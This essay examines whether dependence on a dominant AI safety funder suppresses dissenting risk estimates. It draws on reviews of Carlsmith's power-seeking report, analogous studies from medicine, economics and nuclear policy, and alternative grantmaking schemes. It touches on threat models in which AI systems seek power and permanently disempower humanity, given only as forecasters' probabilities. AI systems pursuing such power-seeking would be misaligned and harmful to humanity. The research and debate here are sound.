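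In 2022 the Future Fund also began a project to get superforecasters' views of the report, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed. Carlsmith (2023) compared their answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each probability in the table is conditional on the steps above it having happened. Daniel Kokotajlo was one of the twelve original reviewers.

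| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look useful | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 75% |
| Unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% | 90% |
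| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 65% |

Thorstad's estimate is tiny mainly because of two steps. He gave a 0.1% chance that safe AI would be much harder to build and a 0.5% chance that a failure would go as far as permanent disempowerment, which multiply to 1 in 200,000. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, but thought people would contain the damage.

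Multiplying the superforecasters' answers gives about 0.2%, well below their overall estimate of 1%. Multiplying Kokotajlo's gives 44%, compared with his overall estimate of 65%. Kokotajlo and Soares both worried that splitting a risk into many steps makes it look smaller. So by publishing these reviews, Open Philanthropy also published criticism of the report's method.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how much to trust superforecasters about events decades away, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. A year after writing the report he had raised his estimate, even though most of the published reviewers' estimates were below his original 5%. That was reasonable, since an author doesn't have to adopt the majority view of his reviewers. But reviewers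 had little reason to think that a low estimate would lower his.

Thorstad has made a similar complaint about Open Philanthropy's reviews in general. He remembers that some of the academics it commissioned were unenthusiastic about its reports, and that it didn't always act in response.

One reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later changed his mind. He initially gave only a 25% chance that people could build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, and put the overall risk at 0.5%. In 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays predicting AGI by 2027. His 0.5% estimate was a tenth of Carlsmith's, so it would be hard to argue that he gave it to please the funder.

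### Grants to people who think the risk is low

A long grant to a known sceptic would be more relevant than a prize or a review. A few grants might qualify, but in each case the funder seems to have been paying for something other than the scepticism.

Thorstad worked at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that Open Philanthropy supported. The institute published his paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, which criticises attempts to prove mathematically that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. Open Philanthropy's money therefore helped support a researcher who put the risk from AI at almost nothing. But the institute covered a wide range of philosophy and economics and chose its own staff, and Open Philanthropy had not hired him to criticise its view of AI.

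Thorstad has kept up the criticism since moving to a university job. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that nobody has established a strong enough version of the claim that AI systems will seek power whatever their final goals. He says the main obstacle to publishing such papers is that journal editors and reviewers think the arguments he attacks are too weak to deserve a reply. An editor at a leading philosophy of science journal told him that even a critical paper might make those arguments look scientific. A philosopher who wants to argue for a low risk estimate may therefore have more trouble with journals than with funders, because other philosophers already agree.

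Nora Belrose, who has argued publicly that AI will be easy to control, is a better example. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,642,273 over four years to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, to fund her interpretability work and hire researchers to help her. The head of EleutherAI described the application process as pleasant and very easy. Open Philanthropy's staff asked about the group's recent research, found that both organizations were interested in the same problems, and spent about an hour discussing plans.

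The grant was for interpretability, and Open Philanthropy's short public description doesn't mention her views on risk. In one way the grant is better evidence of tolerance than a prize, because the funder paid her even though it gained nothing from her disagreement. But it is only one case, and outsiders can't tell how much the staff who approved the grant knew about her opinions.

Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI before he left to start a company, which suggests that a large Coefficient Giving grantee could employ someone with unusually long timelines. But Coefficient Giving pays Epoch mainly for data and research on AI progress, which are useful whether progress is fast or slow. No well-known grant from 2025 or 2026 specifically funded work arguing that AI risk is low.

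### "Hundreds" of grantees who disagree

In lukeprog's quick takes on 14 November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser made the broadest claim about dissent among grantees. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded "hundreds of people" who disagreed with it in major ways about the basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. He thought this was fine and normal.

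Muehlhauser was in a good position to know, and there is no particular reason to doubt him. But he gave only one example, so outsiders can't check how many of these people had disagreed publicly, or how many had done so before they applied. He also said that most of the funder's AI spending went to training people and basic research. Many of the hundreds could be students and fellows who told a grantmaker privately that they weren't convinced.

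He later added a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticised the leading AI companies. The list wrongly included two journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. Muehlhauser corrected the error when Oliver Habryka questioned it. The list was evidence against the view that the funder was protecting AI companies, but it didn't show whether a grantee could call the risk estimates wrong.

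Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but his "honest best guess" was that this was much less true of Good Ventures. He thought that publicly criticising the foundation or Dustin Moskovitz could easily affect whether a grant went through, and that criticising Open Philanthropy could too, though much less. Muehlhauser answered several of Habryka's other points but not this one.

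The two claims are compatible because Muehlhauser was describing disagreement about AI, while Habryka was describing criticism of the funders. Habryka offered no example of a grant lost this way, and Moskovitz has since backed Lightcone Commons. But by then Habryka had spent years building a reputation and finding other donors. A new researcher who criticized Moskovitz couldn't expect the same support.

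Habryka also suspected that Open Philanthropy's staff would judge grants less accurately where Good Ventures had strong opinions about reputation, because the staff had to work closely with the foundation and couldn't disagree with it forever. If he is right, a researcher who criticised Moskovitz might lose a grant because staff had come to think less of the project, and they might sincerely believe the criticism hadn't influenced them.

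### Whether the contest rewarded comfortable criticism

Yudkowsky thinks the contest is evidence against Open Philanthropy. In the thread where he accused the funder of letting low risk estimates control its funding, he said it had predictably given all the money to people who argued for longer timelines and lower risk. He compared this with criticising Stalin by saying that the country needs two Stalins. In his view, the funder wanted to look open to challenge but would reward only critics whose opinions were socially safe.

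He is mostly right about the winners. All six essays gave reasons for longer timelines or less worry about a particular danger. But at least one winner wasn't a sceptic about AI risk in general. Cohen argued only that AI is safe when it imitates people, and has written elsewhere that advanced AI trained to seek rewards could be extremely dangerous.

How suspicious the result looks depends on who entered. If the judges were impartial, the chance of six sceptical winners would have been 1 in 64 if half of the good entries had argued for greater danger, and about 1 in 4 if 80% of them were sceptical. The second figure may be closer, because a contest for challenges to a worried funder would attract less worried people. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a forum page collecting posts about the contest, includes a post arguing that AGI will probably go badly unless people change course.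 Nobody seems to have published how many of the 135 entries took that side.

Yudkowsky cited the contest in reply to the argument that superforecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have given estimates closer to its own. His reply is too broad, because it leaves only high estimates to count as honest. By his reasoning, forecasters who agreed with the funder would be flattering it, and those whose estimates were far lower would be giving it safe criticism.

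Open Philanthropy also paid for or published some high estimates. The worried participants in the institute's study began with a median of 25%, and the published reviews of Carlsmith's report included Soares's 77% and Kokotajlo's 65%. These estimates don't meet Yudkowsky's test of who controlled the money, but they should somewhat reassure a researcher who only wants to know whether it is safe to publish a high estimate.

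"Comfortable" can also mean that the criticism doesn't threaten the funder's spending. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1% chance of human extinction means 80 million expected deaths. Most foundations would think preventing that worth a great deal of money, so a critic who puts the risk at 1% doesn't undermine the case for AI safety grants. At Thorstad's 0.00002%, the figure is about 1,600 deaths. If he were right, the funder could hardly justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on the problem, at least for the sake of people alive today. Open Philanthropy requested and published his review, which is the most uncomfortable criticism in this sense.

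### A prize and a salary

A contest like this attracts outsiders more than the grantees whose silence is in question, because outsiders have no grant to renew. The contest paid $225,000 for 135 entries, or $1,667 per entry. Suppose a researcher lives on a $100,000 yearly grant and thinks a sceptical essay would lower the chance of renewal by 5 percentage points. The expected loss in the first year alone is $5,000, three times the average payment. If they fear a fall of only 1 point, the expected loss is $1,000 and the essay is worth entering.

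Contests also give entrants permission to disagree. The judges had asked for essays on two probabilities, and entrants knew that the judges wanted good arguments for different numbers. An essay about Moskovitz's interest in Anthropic wouldn't have qualified. A grantee who publishes a low estimate outside a contest has no such invitation, and may have to see the same grantmaker six months later.

Funding is better evidence that a funder tolerates dissent when it is promised before the findings are known. Open Philanthropy agreed to support the superforecasters' review before they reached their final estimate of 1%, and it couldn't have been sure that the sceptics in the institute's study wouldn't change their minds. A funder that only wanted agreement would have taken a risk by supporting this work. However, these participants had a limited task, and most of them didn't need the funder for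 their next job.

The Forecasting Research Institute comes closer to being a grantee with funding to lose. Its tournament produced low estimates of AI risk in 2022, and Open Philanthropy then supported its research, paid for the follow-up study and gave it a prize. But the institute collects other people's opinions, so its staff can report a median of 0.12% without believing it.

Belrose's position is more like that of the researchers who say they are afraid, because she holds the unpopular view herself and her grant lasts long enough for her to rely on it. If Coefficient Giving renews it after years of her arguing in public that AI is easy to control, other grantees would have good reason to worry less. If it doesn't, they will probably assume her views were the reason, even if the funder has just lost interest in that kind of interpretability.

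## Evidence from other fields with a dominant funder

Nobody seems to have measured whether dependence on Coefficient Giving changes what AI safety researchers publish. Researchers have looked for similar effects in other fields, from nuclear weapons policy to drug trials. None of those fields is a close match, but in one of them, scientists began to censor themselves even though their funder had defended them and kept paying.

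### Self-censorship when nobody loses a grant

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. That October a congressional staff member sent NIH, apparently by mistake, a list of more than 250 grants that a conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled. NIH reviewed the grants, judged them all scientifically sound and withdrew no money.

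For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) asked the researchers how they had reacted, first interviewing 30 of them and then sending a survey to all 162, of whom 82 replied.

| What researchers reported | Share of 82 | Fear or act |
|---|---|---|
| The controversy had a chilling effect | 71% | Fear |
| NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour | 55% | Fear |
| They felt nervous, fearful or even "paranoid" about the political climate | 54% | Fear |
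| They removed "red flag" words from later NIH applications | 51% | Act |
| They were less likely to get NIH money themselves | 34% | Fear |
| They dropped a study or didn't renew it | 17% | Act |
| They reframed a study to make it less sensitive | 7% | Act |
| They changed jobs | 5% | Act |

About four times as many people reported a chilling effect as dropped a study. A survey that asked AI safety researchers only whether they felt a chilling effect could therefore greatly exaggerate how many had given anything up. Kempner's own summary exaggerates in a similar way, though by less. It says that a quarter of the researchers eliminated whole topics, but that figure includes the 7% who only reframed their studies.

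Changing words was the most common response and the mildest. One researcher who studied sex workers began to call them "women at risk", and NIH's own staff often recommended such changes. Most of the researchers thought this made no difference to their work. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% can't solve the problem by rewording, because the number is the controversial part and they can only publish it or leave it out. The 17% who dropped studies are therefore a better comparison than the 51% who changed words.

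Even the 17% is uncertain, since it represents about 14 people. The true share could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the 80 researchers who didn't reply had dropped a study, to 58%, if all of them had. Three people refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data. Kempner also relied on people's memories of decisions they had made up to three years earlier, and accepted that the study couldn't prove the controversy had caused those decisions.

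Only a third of the researchers thought their own chances of NIH funding had fallen. Kempner's explanation is that many felt safe because they had already censored themselves. Someone who searched NIH's records after 2003 for withdrawn grants would have found none, and would have missed everything in the table. For the same reason, it is less reassuring that nobody in AI safety is known to have lost a grant over a risk estimate.

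The researchers also had few alternatives to NIH, because only federal grants were big enough for the studies they wanted to do. A quarter said they were now more likely to look for money elsewhere, yet all except eight had already applied to NIH again. NIH's support didn't fully reassure them, since Congress controls its budget. Coefficient Giving's grantees are in a similar position if its staff welcome an argument that Good Ventures might not. But politicians had publicly attacked the NIH researchers' work, and nobody has sent Good Ventures a list of grantees whose risk estimates the sender objects to, so the fear in AI safety should be weaker.

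*Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) reports that in 2025 NIH terminated grants concerning sexual and gender minorities 37.8 percentage points more often than the listed words in them would predict, compared with 3.2 points for grants concerning Hispanic people. The subject itself seems to have mattered, so deleting a few words would probably not have protected researchers studying sexual and gender minorities. NIH may have reinstated most of the terminated grants by March 2026.

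### Economists and the flagged words

In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) used the same political change to look for self-censorship without asking anyone about it. In early 2025 the press published a list of words, including "women" and "climate crisis", that US agencies were using to screen research. Rohner and colleagues collected 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists post working papers before journals review them, so the papers show fairly quickly what economists have decided to write.

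The researchers used a language model to find papers whose abstracts used flagged words in connection with gender, race or the environment. They then compared papers written mostly at universities that get an unusually large share of their research money from the federal government with papers from other US universities. After the list of flagged words appeared, the share of papers using them in this way fell by 2.7 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the others. That is roughly a quarter of the share across the whole sample, which was about 11%.

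This finding is based on observed behavior, and the less dependent universities showed no change compared with British ones. The result is still fairly fragile. When the analysis followed individual economists, classified by their own university, the fall was only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. The total number of papers with these words also rose to more than 500 a year in 2024 and 2025, so economists as a whole hadn't abandoned the subjects.

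The fall depended on the share of a university's research money that came from the government, not on the number of dollars. If AI safety works the same way, the share of a nonprofit's budget that comes from Coefficient Giving should matter more than the size of its grant. Some AI safety groups depend on one funder more than most similar organisations do. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), a transcript of a panel discussion, reports a survey of 297 think tanks in 95 countries. Most relied on their biggest donor for 30% of their income or less, and a fifth relied on one donor for at least 80%. The Tarbell Center, with 89% of its listed grants from Coefficient Giving, would belong to that fifth.

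Most of the economists had no federal grant to lose. Only 18% of the US papers acknowledged any federal money, and the fall wasn't confined to those papers. Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship explains the fall better than cancelled grants do. Economists may have been protecting their universities, or their universities may have pressured them, much as a nonprofit's director might ask an employee to soften a draft to protect colleagues. Senior economists responded about as much as junior ones, so job security may not make people as outspoken as one would hope.

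The threat was much more obvious than anything in AI safety. The government had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 National Science Foundation grants by January 2026, and newspapers had printed the forbidden words. The method also detects only a change after a sudden event. If economists had been censoring themselves at a constant rate for years before 2025, Rohner and colleagues would not have detected it.

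Researchers could try a similar comparison in AI safety by checking whether the groups that depended most on Good Ventures became quieter after it announced its withdrawals in June 2024. But Rohner and colleagues needed about 15,000 US papers to detect a modest change, and a few dozen nonprofits write far fewer.

### Choosing people who already agree

Nuclear weapons policy is more like AI safety in some ways. It is a small field that deals with catastrophes nobody can study by experiment, and its analysts mostly work at think tanks that need donors. Egeland and Pelopidas, in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, looked at 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks on foreign affairs and security. All 45 acknowledged receiving money from companies that help make nuclear weapons, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. Funders who want to abolish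 the weapons gave very little by comparison.

They also interviewed analysts and grant managers. Most of the analysts admitted that they had adjusted an argument or avoided a topic so they wouldn't offend a funder, and all of them thought this was a serious problem for the field. Several also said they feared that bold proposals for disarmament would scare off donors. The admissions are better evidence than the stated fears because they describe things people did, though nobody compared early drafts with the published versions.

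Direct censorship was rare. One analyst said a major funder had managed to get a whole project cancelled. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) describes a worse case from the same research, in which a government under an ally's nuclear protection abruptly stopped paying a think tank and bankrupted it. A former employee was sure the reason was political, because the think tank had often questioned nuclear deterrence. Responsible Statecraft is critical of this kind of funding, and its article says nearly all the analysts censored themselves, whereas Egeland and Pelopidas wrote "most".

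The study can't show how much the money changed the field's opinions, because every think tank in the sample took it, leaving no group to compare them with. Some donors also gave only a small part of a think tank's budget, and most think tanks don't publish exact amounts.

Egeland and Pelopidas thought the most important effect was on who gets funded. On the Quincy Institute's panel, Pelopidas called this "perspective filtering". Think tanks know roughly what their funders expect, so they hire people who already agree. Defenders of a think tank often respond to criticism by saying that its analysts believe what they write. Pelopidas replied that they probably do, but that the money has still had an effect if it determined which sincere people were hired.

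Selection is the part of the nuclear study that applies best to AI risk, because it doesn't require a funder to make threats or have a product to protect. But the study measured it least directly. The interviews show that people in the field believe selection happens, but Egeland and Pelopidas didn't follow the applicants whom think tanks turned down.

Pelopidas also quoted a grant manager who said that funding potential critics is a good way to avoid a debate. It wouldn't be very fair to say the same about Open Philanthropy's prizes for sceptical essays, since the funder publicised the winning essays.

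A funder could also try to change the minds of people already in the field, but even changing their topics seems to be expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when NIH invited applications on particular subjects. This study also measures behavior, since its data show who pursued the money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that similarity to a scientist's past work mattered far more than the amount offered. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

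According to an early draft's abstract, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), persuading a scientist to make a fairly small change of direction took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract describes the amount only as substantial.

If established researchers are this hard to move to new topics, a dominant funder probably shapes a field mostly by deciding whom to support and whom to train. That fits the selection explanation for agreement about AI risk. It is much weaker evidence that researchers aren't keeping quiet about their disagreements, because a biologist who changes topic may need new methods, new equipment and a year of reading, while an AI researcher can leave a risk estimate out of a paper in a few seconds. AI safety researchers are also often at the start of their careers, when changing topic is easier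 than it was for the scientists in the NIH data.

### Sponsored trials in medicine

The best measurements of whether funding affects conclusions come from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of every 100 studies with other funding reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

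Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality, but this evidence comes from published studies and doesn't rely on self-reports. The usual checks for bad methods didn't explain the difference between sponsored and other studies. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which keeps people from knowing who got the real treatment.

The conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies. This suggests that some of the influence enters when authors interpret the data. That is worrying for AI risk estimates, which consist almost entirely of interpretation. A drug trial has to report how many patients died, but there is no comparably definite result to limit estimates of the chance of losing control of AI by 2070.

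Newer data support this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in about 80% of trials with mixed funding. A second funder may have made researchers more independent, but companies may also have been more willing to share the cost of trials they expected to fail.

Some studies find no effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reviewed 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients and found no significant link between funding source and conclusions. Of the 40 industry-funded trials, 32 (80%) were positive, compared with 7 of the 11 (64%) that declared funding from other sources. That is a ratio of 1.26, not far below Cochrane's 1.34. Eleven trials are too few to distinguish such a difference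 from chance, so this null result is weak evidence that funding doesn't matter.

One exception comes from animal tests of statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found bigger benefits in the independent studies, even though the conclusions of industry studies were somewhat more likely to be favourable. Perhaps companies want accurate animal results because they pay for the human trials that follow. A university researcher who exaggerates loses much less if the drug later fails.

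A funder's interests can therefore favour accuracy, which is the main reason to be careful about applying the drug figures to Coefficient Giving. A drug company knows which answer it wants before a trial begins, because a good result sells the drug. Coefficient Giving has no product to sell and gains nothing from being wrong about AI. Pelopidas argued on the panel that a funder's conflict of interest matters much more than whether it is public or private. So Cochrane's figure does not show that AI safety researchers are 1.34 times as likely to agree with their funder.

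Coefficient Giving's staff still have reputations to protect. It isn't clear which way Moskovitz and Tuna's old stake in Anthropic would bias risk estimates. A low estimate would suit an AI company that wanted lighter regulation, while a high one would justify the couple's grants.

*He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) compared different kinds of funders more directly. The team asked researchers behind 208 published trials, on subjects such as smoking, diet and sexual health, whether the funder had tried to delay, change or suppress the findings, and 104 replied. Of those who answered, 18% reported at least one attempt, most often reluctance to publish results the funder considered unfavourable. The share was 28% for government bodies that weren't dedicated research agencies. No one whose trial was funded only by philanthropy reported an attempt.

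That zero is mildly good news for philanthropies, but the groups were small and the differences between funders could be chance. Nobody with only industry money reported an attempt either, yet Cochrane's review gives good reason to think that industry money affects conclusions. Funders may rarely need to ask for changes. McCrabb and colleagues counted what researchers said their funders had done, so a researcher who softened a paper without being asked would have answered no to every question. Their sample also excluded any trial whose funder had blocked its publication.

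### The Gates Foundation and malaria

Of these fields, malaria research has the most similar funder but the weakest evidence. In late 2007 Arata Kochi, the head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO), complained to his boss about the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. McNeil (2008) reported in *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* that the foundation had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000, or roughly $150 million a year. Worldwide spending had been as low as $84 million a year in the late 1990s.

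Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were by then in a "cartel". He said that because their funding was linked, each had an interest in protecting the others' work, and independent reviewers were becoming hard to find. He thought these effects were largely unintended. Something similar could happen in AI safety, where the same few people advise several funders.

His example was a plan to give babies doses of an old malaria drug when they came in for vaccinations. Early studies found that it cut cases by about 25%, but each dose protected a child for only a month, and resistance to the drug was growing. When WHO staff expressed doubts, he said, the foundation and the scientists it supported responded with "intense and aggressive opposition".

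Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, replied that it didn't hold scientists captive and encouraged a lot of outside review. WHO's spokeswoman said the memo was the view of one department, and that the agency's policy committees included people without Gates funding.

Kochi wasn't neutral, since he also feared that the foundation would take over WHO's role in making policy. He had already lost a job running WHO's tuberculosis work, partly because he had offended donors. His memo contains an accusation and one example of a dispute, but no count of dropped projects or frightened scientists. The dispute was open, which is some evidence that the money hadn't silenced everyone. But the people objecting worked for WHO, and the foundation's grantees were on the other side.

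Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, agreed with Kochi and said that Gates-funded policy groups were prone to groupthink. He added that scientists were afraid of the head of the foundation's malaria programme, whom he called autocratic, rather than of the foundation itself. Yamada rejected that description. If Attaran was right, grantees' fear may depend less on the size of a funder's budget than on the temperament of the one or two people who approve its grants. The same could be true of Coefficient Giving, and grantees' fear could then change whenever one of those people leaves.

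## Ways to lower the cost of dissent

A grantee who fears the one or two people who approve their grants can wait for them to leave or try to depend on them less. Funders and researchers have tried or proposed many ways to make disagreement less risky. In the cost formula, some of these reduce how much grantees think disagreeing would lower their chance of renewal. Others reduce the share of a budget that comes from one funder or make that money easier to replace. Most do little to reduce the social losses from disagreeing.

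### A longer grant or a second funder

Suppose a researcher lives on $100,000 a year in grants and wants to publish an unusual risk estimate. As in the earlier invented example, the funder refuses 20% of renewals, or 25% if it dislikes what the researcher published. Lost income takes a year to replace.

| Where the $100,000 comes from | Average yearly cost of publishing | Chance of losing it all at next renewal, if silent | The same, after publishing |
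|---|---|---|---|
| One funder, one-year grants | $5,000 | 20% | 25% |
| The same funder, five-year grants | $1,000 | 20% | 25% |
| Two independent funders, one dislikes the estimate | $2,500 | 4% | 5% |
| Two independent funders, both dislike it | $5,000 | 4% | 6.25% |
| Two funders, the second always copies the first | $5,000 | 20% | 25% |

With one-year grants, the researcher faces an extra 5% risk of losing $100,000 at each annual renewal for as long as the funder's staff dislike the estimate. With a five-year grant, the researcher faces that risk only once every five years, and by then some of those staff may have left.

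In the other rows, each funder pays $50,000 a year. If both dislike the estimate, the researcher's expected loss is the same as with one funder, but the chance of losing all the funding at once is much lower. A researcher who thinks the risk is low will often be in this position.

A second funder who always copies the first gives no protection. If the second funder doesn't mind the estimate but copies the first funder half the time, publishing the estimate costs $3,750 a year on average and raises the chance of losing all funding from 12% to 15%.

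Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving tries to be collegial and "share notes" with other funders, and that it often picks the same issues as the OpenAI Foundation. Sharing notes helps funders avoid fraud and duplicated work. They could keep most of that benefit by sharing facts, such as whether a group finished its last project, and keeping their verdicts private until each has decided.

Governments can add funders who answer to quite different people. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads a group of partners with £27 million for alignment research. But the partners include OpenAI and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so this money isn't fully independent.

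The Survival and Flourishing Fund pushes its grantees towards other donors. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), about 28% of that year's money took the form of matching pledges, which organisations can claim only by raising outside donations. This lowers the share that comes from one funder, but it works badly for someone whose view is so unpopular that few donors will give anything to match.

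### The S-process

The S-process ("S" for simulation) gives several people with different opinions a say over the same donor's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) uses it roughly as follows:

1. The donor picks a group of recommenders, who look through the applications.
2. For each application, each recommender draws a curve showing how much good another dollar would do. The curve usually falls as the grant grows.
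3. Software takes turns on the recommenders' behalf. At each turn it assigns a small sum ($1,000 in a 2021 round) to whichever application has the most remaining value on that recommender's curves.
4. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves.
5. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each one directs. The donor sees which grants would follow and can still adjust them.

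For example, suppose a recommender has $80,000 to allocate. She values the first dollar for an interpretability team at 10 and the first dollar for a sceptical researcher at 6, and each value falls by 1 for every $10,000 that recipient gets. The team gets the first $40,000, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6. The software then alternates between them, so the team ends up with $60,000 and the sceptic with $20,000. Another recommender may think the sceptic's work is worthless but can't take that $20,000 away. If the donor gives the first recommender another $20,000, the sceptic gets $10,000 of it.

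So an applicant needs only one recommender to like the proposal. If each of 12 recommenders independently had a 10% chance of liking it, there would be a 72% chance that at least one would. If two such people both had to approve it, its chance of approval would be 1%.

The published results fit this. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), a project called AGI Inherent Non-Safety received $135,000 from the three recommenders on the "Freedom Track" and nothing from the other nine. The next year, the same track supplied 97% of the fund's $1.6 million recommendation for MIRI. This is weaker evidence, because MIRI's president was on the main track and recommenders usually can't fund groups they have an interest in.

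Recommenders who object to a grant can put an asterisk next to it in the public list, which lets them disagree openly without stopping the grant. The Charter Cities Institute got two asterisks in 2024 and still received $119,000.

The process adds independent judgment but not independent funding. Jaan Tallinn was the only donor behind all 12 recommenders in 2025, and he also chooses them. The two projects above are cases of upward dissent, or close to it. Someone who thinks AI poses little danger would need Tallinn to pick a recommender willing to back that view.

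Recommenders can also game the process by ranking a good project low because they expect someone else to pay for it. Habryka told Chen that this is one reason the donor should decide last, after checking everyone's reasoning. He also complained that the fund's managers had introduced a lifetime ban for appearing to advocate violence, even in a joke where a fictional character does so. A fund has good reason to avoid supporting violence, but a vague rule with a permanent penalty makes people cautious about much milder remarks. Habryka now runs a competing platform, so he isn't a neutral witness.

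Lack of time may be the bigger problem. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that the latest round had over 200 applications and that recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on it, or about nine minutes per application. He spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still thought the process was breaking down. Recommenders in a hurry will probably rely more on reputation, which hurts unknown critics most.

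Habryka's platform uses the same basic method but lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't know. It is also open to many donors, none of whom can block another's grants. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) gives the example of one donor who would fund a project up to $100,000 and another who would fund it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000.

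If the donors have equal budgets, the first pays $50,000 and the second pays $100,000. If the project's leader then publishes something that makes the first donor withdraw, the second automatically pays the full $150,000, provided its budget is large enough. The cost formula treats this as replacing all the lost money, but another project further down the second donor's list gets $50,000 less.

The donors aren't completely independent, though. Lightcone Commons announced that Tallinn's $10 million for the first round depended on other donors putting in the same amount, so a large withdrawal could have cost grantees Tallinn's matching money as well as the money withdrawn. Evaluators also earn 2% of the money they direct, or $20,000 on $1 million. An evaluator who wants donors' trust has a reason to avoid recommending people those donors dislike.

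### Regranting

Under regranting, a donor gives individual experts a budget to spend at their discretion. Manifund (2025) gives each of its regrantors at least $100,000 and publishes their reasons for each grant. Regrantors mostly make grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and the money can arrive within a week. The programme makes lost income easier to replace, and a researcher has to convince only one regrantor. Manifund says regranting can help when Open Philanthropy likes a project but can't fund it because of the risk to its reputation.

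For example, Joel Becker gave Rob Long $7,200 in October 2023 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness, a subject that Good Ventures later declined to fund. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Long, who would otherwise have been applying for jobs, a year later founded an organisation that has raised more than $2 million from other funders. Becker's small grant gave Long time to find larger funding.

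Few grantees could live on regrants. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants totalling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,400. The average grant would support the researcher in the table for eight weeks. Some regrantors also work for organisations that have taken money from the biggest funder. They might hesitate to support an attack on it, especially since they have to explain each grant in public.

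Regrantors also influence one another. When Evan Hubinger funded a new research group called Timaeus, two other regrantors added money because of his endorsement, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*. A discouraging comment from a respected regrantor could likewise put others off giving. Timaeus later merged into an organisation that won $160 million from Coefficient Giving, so even a group that starts successfully with other donors may end up taking money from the dominant funder.

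### Guaranteed income and savings

An endowment gives a grantee more security than a five-year grant because the grantee never has to ask for a renewal. If an endowment can safely pay out 4% a year, supporting one researcher on $100,000 a year takes $2.5 million, and supporting an organisation that spends $1 million a year takes $25 million. Tenure gives professors similar security at a university's expense. Neither guarantees that people will speak out, since senior economists avoided flagged words in 2025 about as much as junior ones did.

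Guaranteed money also protects poor research. Five-year grants for ten researchers at $100,000 a year each cost $5 million. If two of them turn out to be bad at the job after a year, the funder spends another $800,000 on work it would rather have stopped. If a good critique of the usual risk estimates is worth $100,000, the extra security makes up for that loss only if it leads to at least eight critiques that nobody would otherwise have published.

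A rolling grant is a compromise in which the funder starts with three years of money and decides each year whether to add another year to the end. A grantee who displeases the funder still has two years to find something else, and the funder can stop paying for bad work sooner than under a five-year grant.

Savings make losing a grant less painful, though no less likely. Yudkowsky has written that he once received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his MIRI salary. He had been paid very little in earlier years, and he understood that the gift was partly meant to let him feel freer to "speak my mind or change my mind". Because the gift didn't need to be renewed, he didn't have to keep the giver happy.

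The second half of Yudkowsky's phrase also matters, because someone whose income depends on a belief has a reason not to examine it closely. Savings could therefore affect what researchers sincerely believe as well as what they publish.

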